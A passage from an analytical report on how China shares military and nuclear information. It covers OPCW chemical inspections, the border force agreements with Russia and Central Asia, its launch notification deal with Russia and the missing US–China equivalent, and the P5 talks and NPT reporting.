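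The inspectors work for an international body rather than for Washington. China also has influence there because it provides over 20% of the budget, the second-largest share, according to the Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025). China accepts inspectors checking facts at its factories but objects to the OPCW assigning blame. When members tasked the OPCW with identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria, China voted against the decision, and from 2018 it opposed the budget five years in a row because the budget funded that work.

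The convention's protection for business secrets met one of China's earliest demands. China also had a commercial reason to join. Members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the convention, so staying out would have cut Chinese manufacturers off from part of the world market.

Perhaps most important, a chemical inspection, like one at a civil nuclear plant, reveals almost nothing about China's nuclear deterrent. China would also keep that deterrent if it gave up chemical weapons. Hou's objection to inspecting "space chemistry" fits this explanation. He presumably meant rocket fuel, and inspecting the plants that make it could reveal something about missile production.

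China does, however, let inspectors into some military sites. In June 2019 the OPCW made a technical visit to a small plant at the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member one such plant to make Schedule 1 chemicals, for instance to test protective equipment. China was willing to show foreigners a military laboratory when the rules were the same for everyone and the work was defensive.

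The convention combined all these advantages, so China's acceptance cannot show which ones were essential. The 1992 objections do show that China was willing to accept far more industrial inspection than it wanted in return for the rest.

### American doubts and China's answer

American officials continued to accuse China of having chemical weapons after inspections began. The Pentagon said in 1999 that China was believed to have an advanced programme, with the full range of traditional agents and several ways to deliver them, including short-range missiles. It repeated the charge of an advanced programme in 2001. In March 2002 Carl Ford, the State Department's head of intelligence, said China's forces had advanced plans for chemical warfare. Two days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China had no chemical weapons and strictly observed the convention.

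More recent accusations concern research. In April 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department thought China appeared to be violating the convention by studying toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents with both civilian and military uses. Pharmaceutical-based agents are adapted from medical drugs, for example to knock people unconscious. Inspections of large factories are poorly suited to detecting this research, because it needs only a laboratory and the same experiments could serve medicine or defence.

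China points to its inspection record, which Shen said in March 2026 included more than 540 industry inspections with no outstanding issue. That is good evidence about the plants inspectors visited, although they may have found problems that China later resolved. Such results are also common, as only 11 of the 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024 raised issues that needed further attention. Routine inspections cannot rule out an undeclared weapons plant or laboratory, because inspectors do not look for one.

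The United States has had the right to request a challenge inspection in China since 1997. It may not have done so because it lacks a precise enough location, or because it fears revealing its sources or prompting a Chinese request in return. The search of the Yinhe, which found nothing, may also have made it more cautious. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried in 1993 that the search would make everyone "super-cautious". Another inspection that found nothing would strengthen China's denials, even if the United States had simply chosen the wrong building.

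## Border force limits with Russia and Central Asia

China lets military officers from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan inspect its army units along its northern and western borders. It also tells those governments every year how many troops and weapons it keeps there. It does this under two agreements that the five countries signed, one on building military confidence in Shanghai in April 1996 and one on reducing forces in Moscow a year later. By contrast, international organisations run the inspections that China accepts at its chemical plants and civil nuclear sites.

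### From border war to negotiation

The agreements covered a border that Eurasia Review's *How Russia And China Learned To Love Their Border* (2026) describes as once among the most militarised in the world. In 1969 China and the Soviet Union fought an undeclared seven-month border war, and both then kept large armies nearby. Neither could easily tell whether a big exercise on the other side was training or preparation for an attack.

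China and the Soviet Union began negotiating in November 1989, six months after Gorbachev's visit to Beijing restored normal relations. A Soviet chart from February 1990, published in the Wilson Center's *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990), records their disagreements. China wanted to limit forces in a fairly narrow zone of equal depth on each side of the border, while the Soviet Union wanted the depth to depend on where the main forces were. The Soviet Union also wanted to be able to meet its obligations by withdrawing equipment, which could later be brought back, rather than scrapping it. China wanted to delete the clause that allowed withdrawal.

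China eventually got a zone of equal depth, but the final agreement lets a government reduce its troops there by moving units out of the zone.

By April 1991 China wanted a single agreement covering the whole subject and a promise from each side not to attack the other with its border forces, according to *Third Round of Soviet-Chinese Negotiations*, a memo by the Soviet officials Kireyev and Krivitsky (1991). The Soviet Union broke up that December. Russia and the three Central Asian states resumed the talks in 1992 and negotiated as one side, which the agreements call the Joint Party.

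Article 1 of the Shanghai agreement contains the promise China had asked for. A Russian deputy foreign minister called the agreement a de facto non-aggression pact, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *MOSCOW VERSUS THE FAR EAST ON RUSSO-CHINESE BORDER*. When the second agreement was signed in Moscow, President Jiang Zemin called it the Asia-Pacific region's first treaty on reducing military forces, RFE/RL (1997) reported.

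### Limits on exercises

Both agreements apply to a zone reaching 100 km into each side's territory, along a border of more than 7,000 km. They divide the border into two sections. The eastern section is the long Russian–Chinese border between Mongolia and North Korea. The western section covers China's borders with the Central Asian states and a short stretch of its border with Russia.

The 1996 agreement, whose text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996), bans exercises directed against the other side and limits the size of all others. In the eastern section the rules tighten as an exercise gets larger:

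| Troops in the exercise | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| 9,000 or more | Give notice, but only voluntarily |
| 13,000 or more | Invite observers, but only voluntarily |
| 25,000 or more | Invite observers if the other side does the same |
| More than 25,000 | Give at least ten days' notice, and hold no more than one such exercise a year |
| 35,000 or more | Invite observers |
| More than 40,000 | Not hold the exercise |

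In the western section, where both sides had far fewer troops, the limit is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks.

These thresholds are high enough that an exercise by 20,000 troops already stationed in the eastern section requires no notice. But a government that brings in 9,000 troops or 250 tanks from outside the zone must announce it, because reinforcements are a better sign of a coming attack than local training. The notice must include the number of troops, tanks, heavy guns and aircraft, and the activity's purpose and timetable. Up to six observers may attend an exercise, but the host sets the rules on where they may go and what they may watch.

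No more than one regiment may take part in a live-fire exercise within 15 km of the border. Neither side may deploy new units within 10 km of the border, except border troops.

Under the 1996 agreement, a side that has doubts about the other's activities can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. The side being questioned may also invite the other to visit, but "at its own discretion", so neither has a right to inspect.

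### Ceilings on troops and weapons

The 1997 agreement added ceilings and inspections. Its text is available through the Kazakh law that ratified it, in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*. China has the same limits as the other four countries combined:

| Limit for each side | Eastern section | Western section | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 104,400 | 11,000 | 115,400 |
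| Air force and air defence aviation personnel | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Border troops | 38,500 | 16,500 | 55,000 |
| Tanks | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 |
| Armoured vehicles | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 |
| Artillery of 122 mm or more | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 |

Border troops may have another 820 armoured vehicles and 80 helicopters. Each side had two years to get down to these levels.

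The ceilings allow exceptions. During planned personnel changeovers, a side may exceed its limit of 130,400 ground and air personnel by up to 35%, or about 45,600 people, for up to 90 days. Equipment passing through the zone does not count toward the ceilings if it leaves within 15 days.

The agreement also excludes the weapons that matter most to nuclear deterrence. It defines a tactical missile as one with a range of up to 500 km, so it does not count launchers for longer-range missiles. Russian government experts said at the time that it would not affect strategic missile forces, long-range aviation or the navy (Business Standard, 1997). The 1996 agreement limits naval forces in one respect, allowing each side at most four river warships in the zone at once, and only temporarily.

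### Annual data and inspections

By 15 December each year, the two sides exchange data on their forces in the zone as they will stand on 1 January. They list each unit, down to separate battalions and squadrons, with its name, commanding formation, base coordinates, number of personnel and number of weapons of each type. New START required similar detail about missile bases.

Each side can then check the other's data. While the reductions were under way, it could carry out three inspections a year in each section. The limit is now two:

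2 sides × 2 sections × 2 inspections = 8 inspections a year

The inspecting side chooses a site from the other's declarations and gives at least ten days' notice, naming the site and the border crossing its team will use. The host cannot refuse, though it can postpone the visit in an emergency beyond its control. The host shows arriving inspectors a plan of the site, briefs them for up to an hour and explains any difference between the declared figures and what is there that day. The inspectors can stay for 24 hours and bring binoculars, cameras and tape measures.

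The rules include a form of managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors may not enter rooms whose entrances are less than two metres wide, which is too narrow for a tank. If the host keeps them away from something larger, it must declare whether any weapons limited by the agreement are inside, and how many. At the end, the heads of the inspection and escort teams sign a report.

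Inspectors can also visit undeclared sites. A side that suspects hidden forces must first ask for an explanation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the side can use one of its inspections to search up to 16 square kilometres, compared with 1,000 under the nuclear test ban treaty. Russia obtained an exemption from on-site inspection for two special districts around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok, its main cities in the zone.

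Ten days' notice is long enough to drive surplus tanks out of a camp, so the inspections are better at confirming data that both sides want to keep accurate than at catching a determined cheat. Chemical inspectors may give as little as two days' notice.

### Nearly three decades of inspections

The first trial inspection took place in Russia's Primorye region on 11–16 October 1999, after the 1997 agreement came into force, according to FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas News*. That was almost ten years after the talks began.

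The agreement's original term ended on 31 December 2020, but it renews automatically for five years at a time unless one side objects. It was still operating in 2026, so it must have renewed in 2020 and 2025, and the present term runs to the end of 2030. The 1996 agreement has no end date, but either side can leave it with six months' notice.

In April 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, marked the first agreement's 30th anniversary with a letter to the joint group that supervises both agreements. He called the agreements a successful example of how to build trust and keep a border peaceful, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026). The year's first inspections began the following month, and the two sides still hold eight a year, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia,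 Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026).

Du and Chu (2026) covered the first two inspections in Chinese for the military newspaper PLA Daily. A nine-member team led by a Russian lieutenant colonel spent three days inspecting an army patrol-boat unit in north-eastern China. The hosts described the unit's bases and how many of its personnel were present, then showed the team the equipment stores and barracks. Nine Chinese inspectors then crossed into Russia to inspect an air defence missile brigade at Birobidzhan. The 1997 text allows only seven inspectors in a team, so either the teams included support staff or the parties have since changed the rule.

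A few days later, a team under a Kazakh officer inspected a regiment in Xinjiang. The hosts briefed the team on the regiment's personnel and equipment models, and the team then examined several storehouses, as Wang and Gao (2026) reported in the same newspaper. The third round was on the Kyrgyz border. In the last round, at the end of August, Chinese officers visited a Russian rocket artillery brigade in Primorye, and the other side's team then inspected a military command in Heilongjiang province, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026). The two sides thus used their whole quota, with two rounds in each section.

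Both countries' media reported only good results. The Russian news agency Tass said the Chinese inspectors in Birobidzhan had confirmed that Russia fully met its obligations, according to Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’*.

Outsiders cannot check those statements. Both agreements make the data and anything inspectors learn confidential, and neither side may publish it or pass it to another country without the other's consent. Under the 1996 agreement, this duty continues even if the agreement ends. Researchers can therefore read the ceilings but not the declarations, and cannot tell how close either army is to its limits. The parties may have had no complaints, or they may have settled their complaints privately.

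### Why China agreed

The data China hands over would be of little use to anyone planning to destroy its nuclear weapons. The zone on China's side of the border covers roughly 700,000 square kilometres, about 7% of the country, and China's three desert silo fields lie far outside it. Knowing where a tank regiment is based in Heilongjiang would help an invading army but not an attacker looking for missiles. If the survivability argument is a real reason for China's nuclear secrecy, we would expect China to share this kind of data while keeping its nuclear forces secret. However, Russia also had strategic forces to protect, so the decision to leave such weapons out may not have been China's alone.

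Equal limits also suited China. Russia's eastern cities and the Trans-Siberian Railway lie close to the border, so a zone of equal depth covers much of the territory where Russia would naturally keep its troops. China has more room to station forces further back. FAS's *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* reports that Russia expected to cut its forces in the zone by 15%, but gives no equivalent figure for China. In three-way nuclear talks, by contrast, China would start with by far the smallest nuclear force.

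Confidentiality lets China share military data with its neighbours without sharing it with the United States. But Chinese officials cannot object in principle to giving another power military data or letting its officers check it, because China has done both since the 1990s. China also does not always need an international agency to act as an intermediary with the inspectors. It has been willing to share information its military usually keeps secret when it gets the same information in return.

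Friendship with Russia made the border agreements easier, and the two countries have also agreed to notify each other of missile launches. But the Soviet Union had been China's main enemy until the 1980s, and the talks began within months of their reconciliation. The agreements were partly a way to build the trust that Chinese officials say transparency requires. China first obtained a promise that neither side would attack, then exchanged figures and admitted inspectors. It seems to want the same order in nuclear matters, with a no-first-use commitment before any exchange of figures.

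Progress on the border dispute also helped, since the two sides could not measure 100 km from a line they disagreed about. China and Russia, for example, signed an agreement on the western section of their border in 1994. But some of the border was still unsettled when the parties signed the Moscow agreement. China and Kazakhstan agreed on the last stretch of theirs five months later, in September 1997 (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *1997年中华人民共和国和哈萨克斯坦共和国关于中哈国界的补充协定*, 1997). Talks between China and Russia continued until 2004, according to the Russian diplomat Vitaly Vorobyov. The Moscow agreement therefore let the parties adjust the zone once they had fixed the border.

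### The weaker agreement with India

China and India have never agreed on their border. In November 1996, seven months after the Shanghai signing, they reached a similar agreement for the *Line of Actual Control*, which separates the territory each holds. It built on a 1993 agreement to keep the peace there, according to ICPS (1997).

The text, reproduced in Rediff's *The Historic Treaty*, begins with almost the same promise not to attack. Both sides must avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops near the line and give notice of those above about 5,000. Combat aircraft may not fly within 10 km of the line without permission. On reductions, the two governments promised to limit their forces in certain zones and exchange data on those forces, but they had not yet settled the zones or the ceilings. The agreement provides for no routine inspections.

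It also acknowledges that some of its provisions depend on the two countries agreeing on where the line runs, which they still have not done. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, and at least 24 died.

China accepted ceilings and inspections with Russia but not with India, and an obvious reason is that the line between China and India is disputed. China's view of India as a rival may also have contributed, and India may have been no keener than China to reveal its forces. The comparison suggests that China's willingness to exchange conventional military data depends heavily on which neighbour is involved and the state of their dispute.

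## Missile launch notification with Russia and the missing US agreement

The border agreements leave out long-range missiles, but since 2010 a separate agreement has required China to tell Russia about some of its launches. China has never made the same promise to the United States, although it warned Washington before one test in 2024.

### Minutes to judge a launch

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. In that time, satellites and radars must detect the launch and track where the missile is going, officers must judge whether it is a test or an attack, and leaders must decide how to respond. The officers have a few minutes to make their judgement, which is much easier if they already know the date, launch site and ocean impact area of a planned test.

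False alarms are a more realistic danger than a government sending a false notice to cover an attack. A surprise attack on a large nuclear force would need hundreds of missiles, and a notice for one could not explain the rest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) points out that the early-warning system China is building might mistake an American missile test for an attack. That mistake would be especially dangerous if China adopts launch on warning, so China has more reason than before to want American notices.

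### The US–Soviet model

The United States and the Soviet Union developed their launch notification rules in stages. A 1971 agreement required each country to notify the other only of launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required them to warn ships and aircraft three to five days before any dangerous activity. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) explains that these warnings identify an area to avoid, but the country issuing them does not have to disclose that the reason is a missile.

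That left gaps, according to Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009), because neither country had to announce a launch of just one missile within its own territory, and the SALT II treaty did not require notice of submarine launches. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of all intercontinental and submarine-launched missile launches. Negotiators wrote this into their draft of the START treaty on strategic weapons, but START was not finished, so in May 1988 the United States suggested a separate agreement. The two sides signed it in Moscow on 31 May, and it took effect that day.

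PNND's *Agreement Between the United States and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments set up in 1987 to exchange such messages.

The 1988 agreement still operates, although New START has expired. Alberque and colleagues contrast the 1988 agreement with two more ambitious US–Russian plans that failed because of mistrust and disputes over missile defence: a joint centre to share early-warning data, and a wider system of notices before and after launches. They conclude that modest agreements with clear terms tend to last.

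### What China promised Russia

China and Russia signed their launch notification agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009, and it entered into force on 16 December 2010. It covers all space rocket launches, but covers ballistic missile launches only if the missile has a range of more than 2,000 km and flies towards the other country. For China that means launches to the west, north-west, north or north-east, and for Russia launches to the east, north-east, south-east or south.

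The definition of a ballistic missile is open to dispute. The missile must be a means of delivering weapons and follow a ballistic path for most of its flight, so the definition might not cover an interceptor tested against a satellite or a weapon that glides through the atmosphere for most of its journey.

Both sides also kept the right to withhold notice of a missile launch "in exceptional cases" for the first five years. For the next five, each could withhold no more than two notices a year. Two unannounced missiles would be too few to disarm Russia but could still alarm it, and a government would probably use the exemption for its newest and least familiar weapons.

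The agreement requires notice of both planned and completed launches. Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch notification* reports that it also sets the deadlines, the contents of each notice and how long a notice stays valid, but gives no details. The notices are confidential, and Russia may not share China's with anyone else. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many launches China has announced or how often it has used its exemption.

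Even this much disclosure was unusual for China. According to RFE/RL, when China and Russia signed the agreement, Li Daguang of China's National Defense University called ballistic missile launches "core state secrets rarely disclosed to other countries" and said the agreement showed how special the relationship was.

The defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Sergei Shoigu, extended the agreement by ten years on 15 December 2020, one day before it would have expired. According to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, the extension took effect immediately. But Russia's lower house ratified it only in October 2021, and China's Foreign Ministry said that it came into force on 1 December 2021, according to CGTN (2021). The two sides presumably kept sending notices in the meantime. The agreement now runs until 16 December 2030, according to TASS's *Russia's lower house extends ballistic missile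 launch notification deal with China*. It is unclear whether each side may still withhold notice of two launches a year.

A Russian statement on the extension, carried by the defence site dfnc.ru, said the agreement had increased trust and openness. It added that the extension was especially relevant because the United States was deploying missile defences around the world and intended to place medium-range missiles in Asia. So the agreement reduces the risk of accidents between the two neighbours, but Moscow also presents it as a sign that they stand together against Washington.

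### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary commitments dating from 2002, is meant to make launch notices standard practice worldwide. Its 145 subscribing states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. China, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined despite decades of efforts to persuade them, according to Alberque and colleagues.

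| | US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | China–Russia agreement, 2009 | Hague Code, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notices | The other party | The other party, in confidence | All subscribing states |
| Missiles covered | All intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | Range above 2,000 km, if fired towards the other party | Ballistic missiles |
| Space rockets | Not covered | All | Covered |
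| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permitted silence | None | "Exceptional cases" to 2015, then two missile launches a year to 2020 | None specified |

The Code is weaker than the agreement with Russia in that it is not legally binding, but China would still be telling far more states about far more launches if it joined. It would be expected to notify the United States, Japan and India even of a missile fired from one part of China to another, away from Russia. Joining would also fit poorly with Beijing's general doctrine. China's State Council Information Office describes launch notices as something China gives voluntarily to "relevant countries", but under the Code China could not choose which launches to announce or which states to tell.

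Staying out disadvantages China too, because it does not receive the notices that subscribers send one another. The disadvantage was small when China had little early-warning equipment, but it is growing as China builds more. Alberque and colleagues recommend that a coalition of East Asian states encourage China to join.

### The Pacific test of September 2024

China's agreement with Russia probably did not require it to announce the intercontinental missile it fired from Hainan on 25 September 2024. The missile flew roughly eastwards over the Pacific, and the agreement does not list east among the directions for Chinese launches. If the agreement's extension left that list unchanged, China warned Moscow voluntarily, as it did Washington.

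China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not say how far ahead China sent the warnings or what they contained. The choice of recipients makes some sense for preventing a false alarm, because the United States and Russia have the most capable early-warning systems and France has territory in the South Pacific. The choice makes less sense as a safety measure, because China left out Japan and the Philippines.

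The Pentagon welcomed the notice as a step in the right direction. Japan complained that it had received none, and New Zealand called the test itself unwelcome. These reactions are compatible because a notice can help an early-warning officer recognize that a missile is not an attack, but it does not reassure a Pacific government that objects to China using the ocean as a target range.

Alberque and colleagues treat the notice as a potentially positive shift and want American leaders to build on it at summits with China. But they see ample evidence that China does not value missile notifications, and they criticise an earlier study by Frank O'Donnell for assuming that it does. One notice does not settle that dispute, because China had an unusual reason to send it. An unannounced missile heading across the Pacific would have been far more alarming than one landing in a Chinese desert.

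### Promises and phone lines with Washington

Beijing and Washington promised in June 1998 not to aim their strategic nuclear weapons at one another, and they repeated this in 2009. China and Russia had made each other the same promise in 1994, and all five recognised nuclear-weapon states made a similar one in 2000 and again in 2022.

Promises about where missiles are aimed are purely declaratory. Nobody outside a missile unit can see where its missiles are aimed, and a crew can load new target coordinates quickly. The promise means even less for Chinese missiles that have no warheads on them in peacetime. A launch notice commits a country to less, but the other side can check it within a day by watching whether a missile takes off from and lands in the stated areas.

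China and the United States also set up a hotline in 1998. Alberque and colleagues list eight hotlines that China shares, including lines to Russia, India, Japan and Taiwan. Beijing evidently does not object to hotlines, and a launch notice could go through an existing one. But a hotline does not oblige either government to send anything, or even to answer a call.

In November 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda, neither of which requires China to announce a missile launch. One set up a voluntary system for notifying each other of major military activities, such as new policy papers and exercises. The other set out rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that meet at sea or in the air.

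Contacts between the two militaries also stop and start. In November 2024, two months after the Pacific test, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, the first breakdown in those talks for a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). The United States and Russia have kept exchanging launch notices through much worse relations because a binding agreement requires them to.

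### The memorandum of 2026

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two countries also agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's one-page statement gave few details, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Nothing published about the memorandum indicates that it will cover missile launches.

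The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they agreed practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, but does not mention a signing. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that, according to China's defence ministry, the group discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed.

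China may not be responsible for the delay. On 15 November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Profile, cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. Negotiators were trying to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen four days later. They seem to have missed that date, and neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. The Shenzhen declaration, as published by Xinhua, does not mention launch notices.

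### Why there is no US–China agreement

According to Alberque and colleagues, China says it resists a launch agreement with the United States because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. These concerns have some basis, because the 24 hours' notice required by the 1988 agreement would let a ship travelling at 20 knots move almost 900 km closer to the impact area, and an aircraft could come from much further away. American crews could then track the warhead as it fell and record the missile's radio signals, which would help them judge its range and accuracy.

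But the objection is much stronger for tests that stay inside China than for those that land in the open ocean. A missile that lands in the ocean endangers ships and aircraft, so China has to warn them anyway, and the US Navy already learns from those warnings where to look. A test inside China is easier to keep private. Beijing could protect such tests by copying its terms with Russia, which exempt missiles flying away from the other party. Under those terms, China would not have to notify Washington of a missile fired west into its own desert, away from the United States.

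The two objections that best explain China's other nuclear refusals, survivability and inequality, hardly apply to launch notification. Notice of a test from a known range does not help an attacker find or count China's hidden missiles. It also does not make an unequal balance permanent, since neither side gives up any weapons. If these were Beijing's only concerns, a launch agreement should have been one of the easiest measures for it to accept.

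That leaves politics as the more likely obstacle. China signed with Russia when relations were good, and it generally holds that trust must come before transparency. It may also think that making military encounters safer would encourage the United States to operate more freely near China's coast. But hostile countries, including India and Pakistan, have made this kind of agreement.

Acton and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment proposed a launch notification agreement among China, Russia and the United States in 2021. Russia already exchanges notices with each of the other two, so only the link between China and the United States is missing. Russia cannot supply it by forwarding notices, because its agreement with China forbids that. The proposed agreement would oblige China to notify Washington directly, as it did in September 2024, even when relations were bad or China would rather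 not discuss the missile.

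## The five-power talks, the nuclear glossary and treaty reports

China has not promised to warn Washington of missile launches, but it discusses nuclear policy with American officials in the *P5 process*, an irregular series of talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The five governments also report on their nuclear policies to the NPT's other members. China led one of the group's few joint projects, a glossary of nuclear terms.

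### How the P5 process works

Britain set up the process in 2009, according to the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025). The five governments held their first conference in London that year and six more by September 2016. Each conference produced a joint statement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

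The five powers take turns as chair, who convenes meetings but cannot impose decisions because the group works by consensus. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) describes the talks as a political dialogue with no treaty basis, formal mandate or binding obligations, and very little public output. Arms Control Today reports that deputy ministers attend some sessions and technical experts attend others, but that the five countries' leaders have never met in this format. Britain says the talks are not a format for negotiating binding measures to reduce risk.

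New START had a stronger forum, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. Either side could call an extra session, and each could question the other about data they had exchanged. The P5 process has no such data to discuss and deals mainly with doctrine. American officials could ask China whether a conventional attack on Chinese missiles would count as first use, but they would have no right to an answer.

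### Meetings from 2019 to 2026

The talks stalled after 2016. China hosted a conference in Beijing in January 2019 to restart them, and France hosted the tenth conference in Paris in December 2021. On 3 January 2022 the five leaders issued their joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attributes the statement to China's "active efforts".

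The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) reports that the 2022 statement set no limits on anyone's forces and that China and France are both enlarging their arsenals. China still denies taking part in an arms race. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) calls giving up first use the "logical first step" in carrying out the statement. China is thus using the statement to argue for a policy the other four powers have not adopted.

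Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders' statement. Britain says the war has limited progress in the talks, but the five powers kept discussing doctrine.

China coordinated the process from August 2024 to August 2025. It had just broken off its bilateral arms control talks with the United States, yet in December 2024 it invited American officials to a five-power expert meeting in Dubai. It may have found the P5 talks easier to continue because they were not a favour to Washington and because leaving would have meant abandoning a forum it chaired. The published account, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), is five sentences long. It describes the discussion as candid and timely but does not disclose what the participants said about their doctrines.

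Britain took the chair of the five-power talks in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). France now holds the chair, and in April 2026 its foreign minister said the five would be urged to discuss a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the test ban treaty and future talks on strategic stability.

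Officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual disarmament debate. They did not publicise the meeting; Arms Control Today learned of it from several diplomats who spoke anonymously. By November none of the five governments had described what happened, so it is unclear whether the officials discussed the French agenda. The NPT's other members have no basis for judging whether the talks are bringing disarmament closer.

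### The glossary of nuclear terms

China coordinated work on the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*. It submitted the first edition on behalf of all five governments in 2015, and a second followed in 2022. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the glossary has increased trust among the five and helped prevent miscalculation.

Shared definitions can matter a great deal in arms control. New START limited "deployed" warheads, and its definition would have excluded nearly all of China's. China's launch agreement with Russia also depends on what counts as a ballistic missile. Governments may find it easier to agree on such terms before a negotiation, when the wording does not yet determine whose weapons a treaty will limit.

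But many of their disagreements would remain even if they agreed on every definition. Britain and China both say they keep a "minimum" nuclear force, but only Britain publishes a ceiling. They could agree on what the word means without China revealing how many warheads it considers the minimum.

Other important terms remain unsettled. In 2025, ten years after the glossary first appeared, Britain wrote that there was still no common definition of *irreversibility*, which roughly means making disarmament hard to undo. Britain had also told the 2022 NPT review conference that aspects of transparency were poorly understood and sometimes contested. China counts its no-first-use policy as transparency, whereas many non-nuclear states use the word mainly for published numbers. They disagree about which information governments should disclose, so a definition would settle the dispute only if one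 side gave way.

The glossary also did little to meet the demands of non-nuclear states, which came to the 2015 conference wanting a standard reporting form. Hartwell and Spilman describe the glossary as the most tangible step the nuclear-weapon states took. Defining terms does not require China to disclose military information, which may be one reason it was willing to lead the work.

### The 2013 reporting framework

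In 2010 the NPT's members agreed that they should all report regularly on how they were carrying out the treaty, and encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard reporting form. In 2013 the five instead adopted a common framework, with shared headings for disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The framework standardises the topics the reports cover, but not the facts they give about each one. All five states submitted reports in 2014, but these differed so much in structure and detail that they were hard to compare. China's 2026 report and the UK Government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026) follow the same framework. The British column below draws on the draft that the UK circulated for comment in March 2025.

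| Subject | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | No figure | No more than 260 warheads |
| Delivery systems | Names five missiles but gives no quantities | Four submarines, with at least one always at sea |
| Fissile material | Supports negotiating a ban on production for weapons; no stock figure | No production for weapons since 1995; declared its total stocks in 1998 |
| Dismantlement | Closed weapons plants in Chongqing, Qinghai and elsewhere; reports no dismantled warheads | Cites past reductions; placed surplus military material under safeguards |
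| When it would use nuclear weapons | Never first | Only in extreme self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies; otherwise deliberately ambiguous |
| Readiness | "Moderate" alert | Several days' notice to fire |
| Who gives the order | Central Military Commission | Prime minister |

Britain publishes a ceiling on its warheads but is vague about when it would use them, while China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first but is vague about how many it has. Each considers its own ambiguity compatible with transparency. Britain's ceiling is easier to test than China's pledge. If another government found evidence of 300 British warheads, it would know that Britain had misstated its limit, but it could observe very little in peacetime that would prove China intended to break its pledge. Britain can also publish its total more safely because its submarines are hidden.

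The United States told the 2026 review conference that it had been open about its stockpile "as recently as September 2023" and that it observes a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. In 2010 it had disclosed a stockpile of 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, along with annual figures back to 1962. By September 2020 the total was 3,750. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, the latest U.S. national report commits the country to keeping a human "in the loop" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

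France (2025) submitted a 38-page report covering 2022 to 2026. French officials present their reporting as a model of transparency and contrast it with China's. They cite the cuts France made in the 1990s and its 2008 declaration on the composition of its arsenal. France also invites other governments to comment on its reports.

Western governments can become less open over time. *UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reported that in 2021 Britain raised the planned ceiling on its warhead stockpile by more than 40% and stopped publishing how many warheads it keeps operational. These disclosures were voluntary, so governments could end them without breaking a treaty. China, however, has never published a warhead total.

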